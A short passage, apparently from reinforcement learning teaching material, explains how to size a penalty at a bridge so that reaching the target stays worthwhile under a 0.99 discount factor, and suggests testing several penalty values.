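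The penalty must exceed anything the pay-off could save, but be small enough that arriving is still better for the agent than never arriving. With a discount factor of 0.99, walking forever has a value of −100, so a penalty of several hundred at the bridge would make the agent stay away from the target. Trying several penalties between these limits shows whether the score depends on which one is used.
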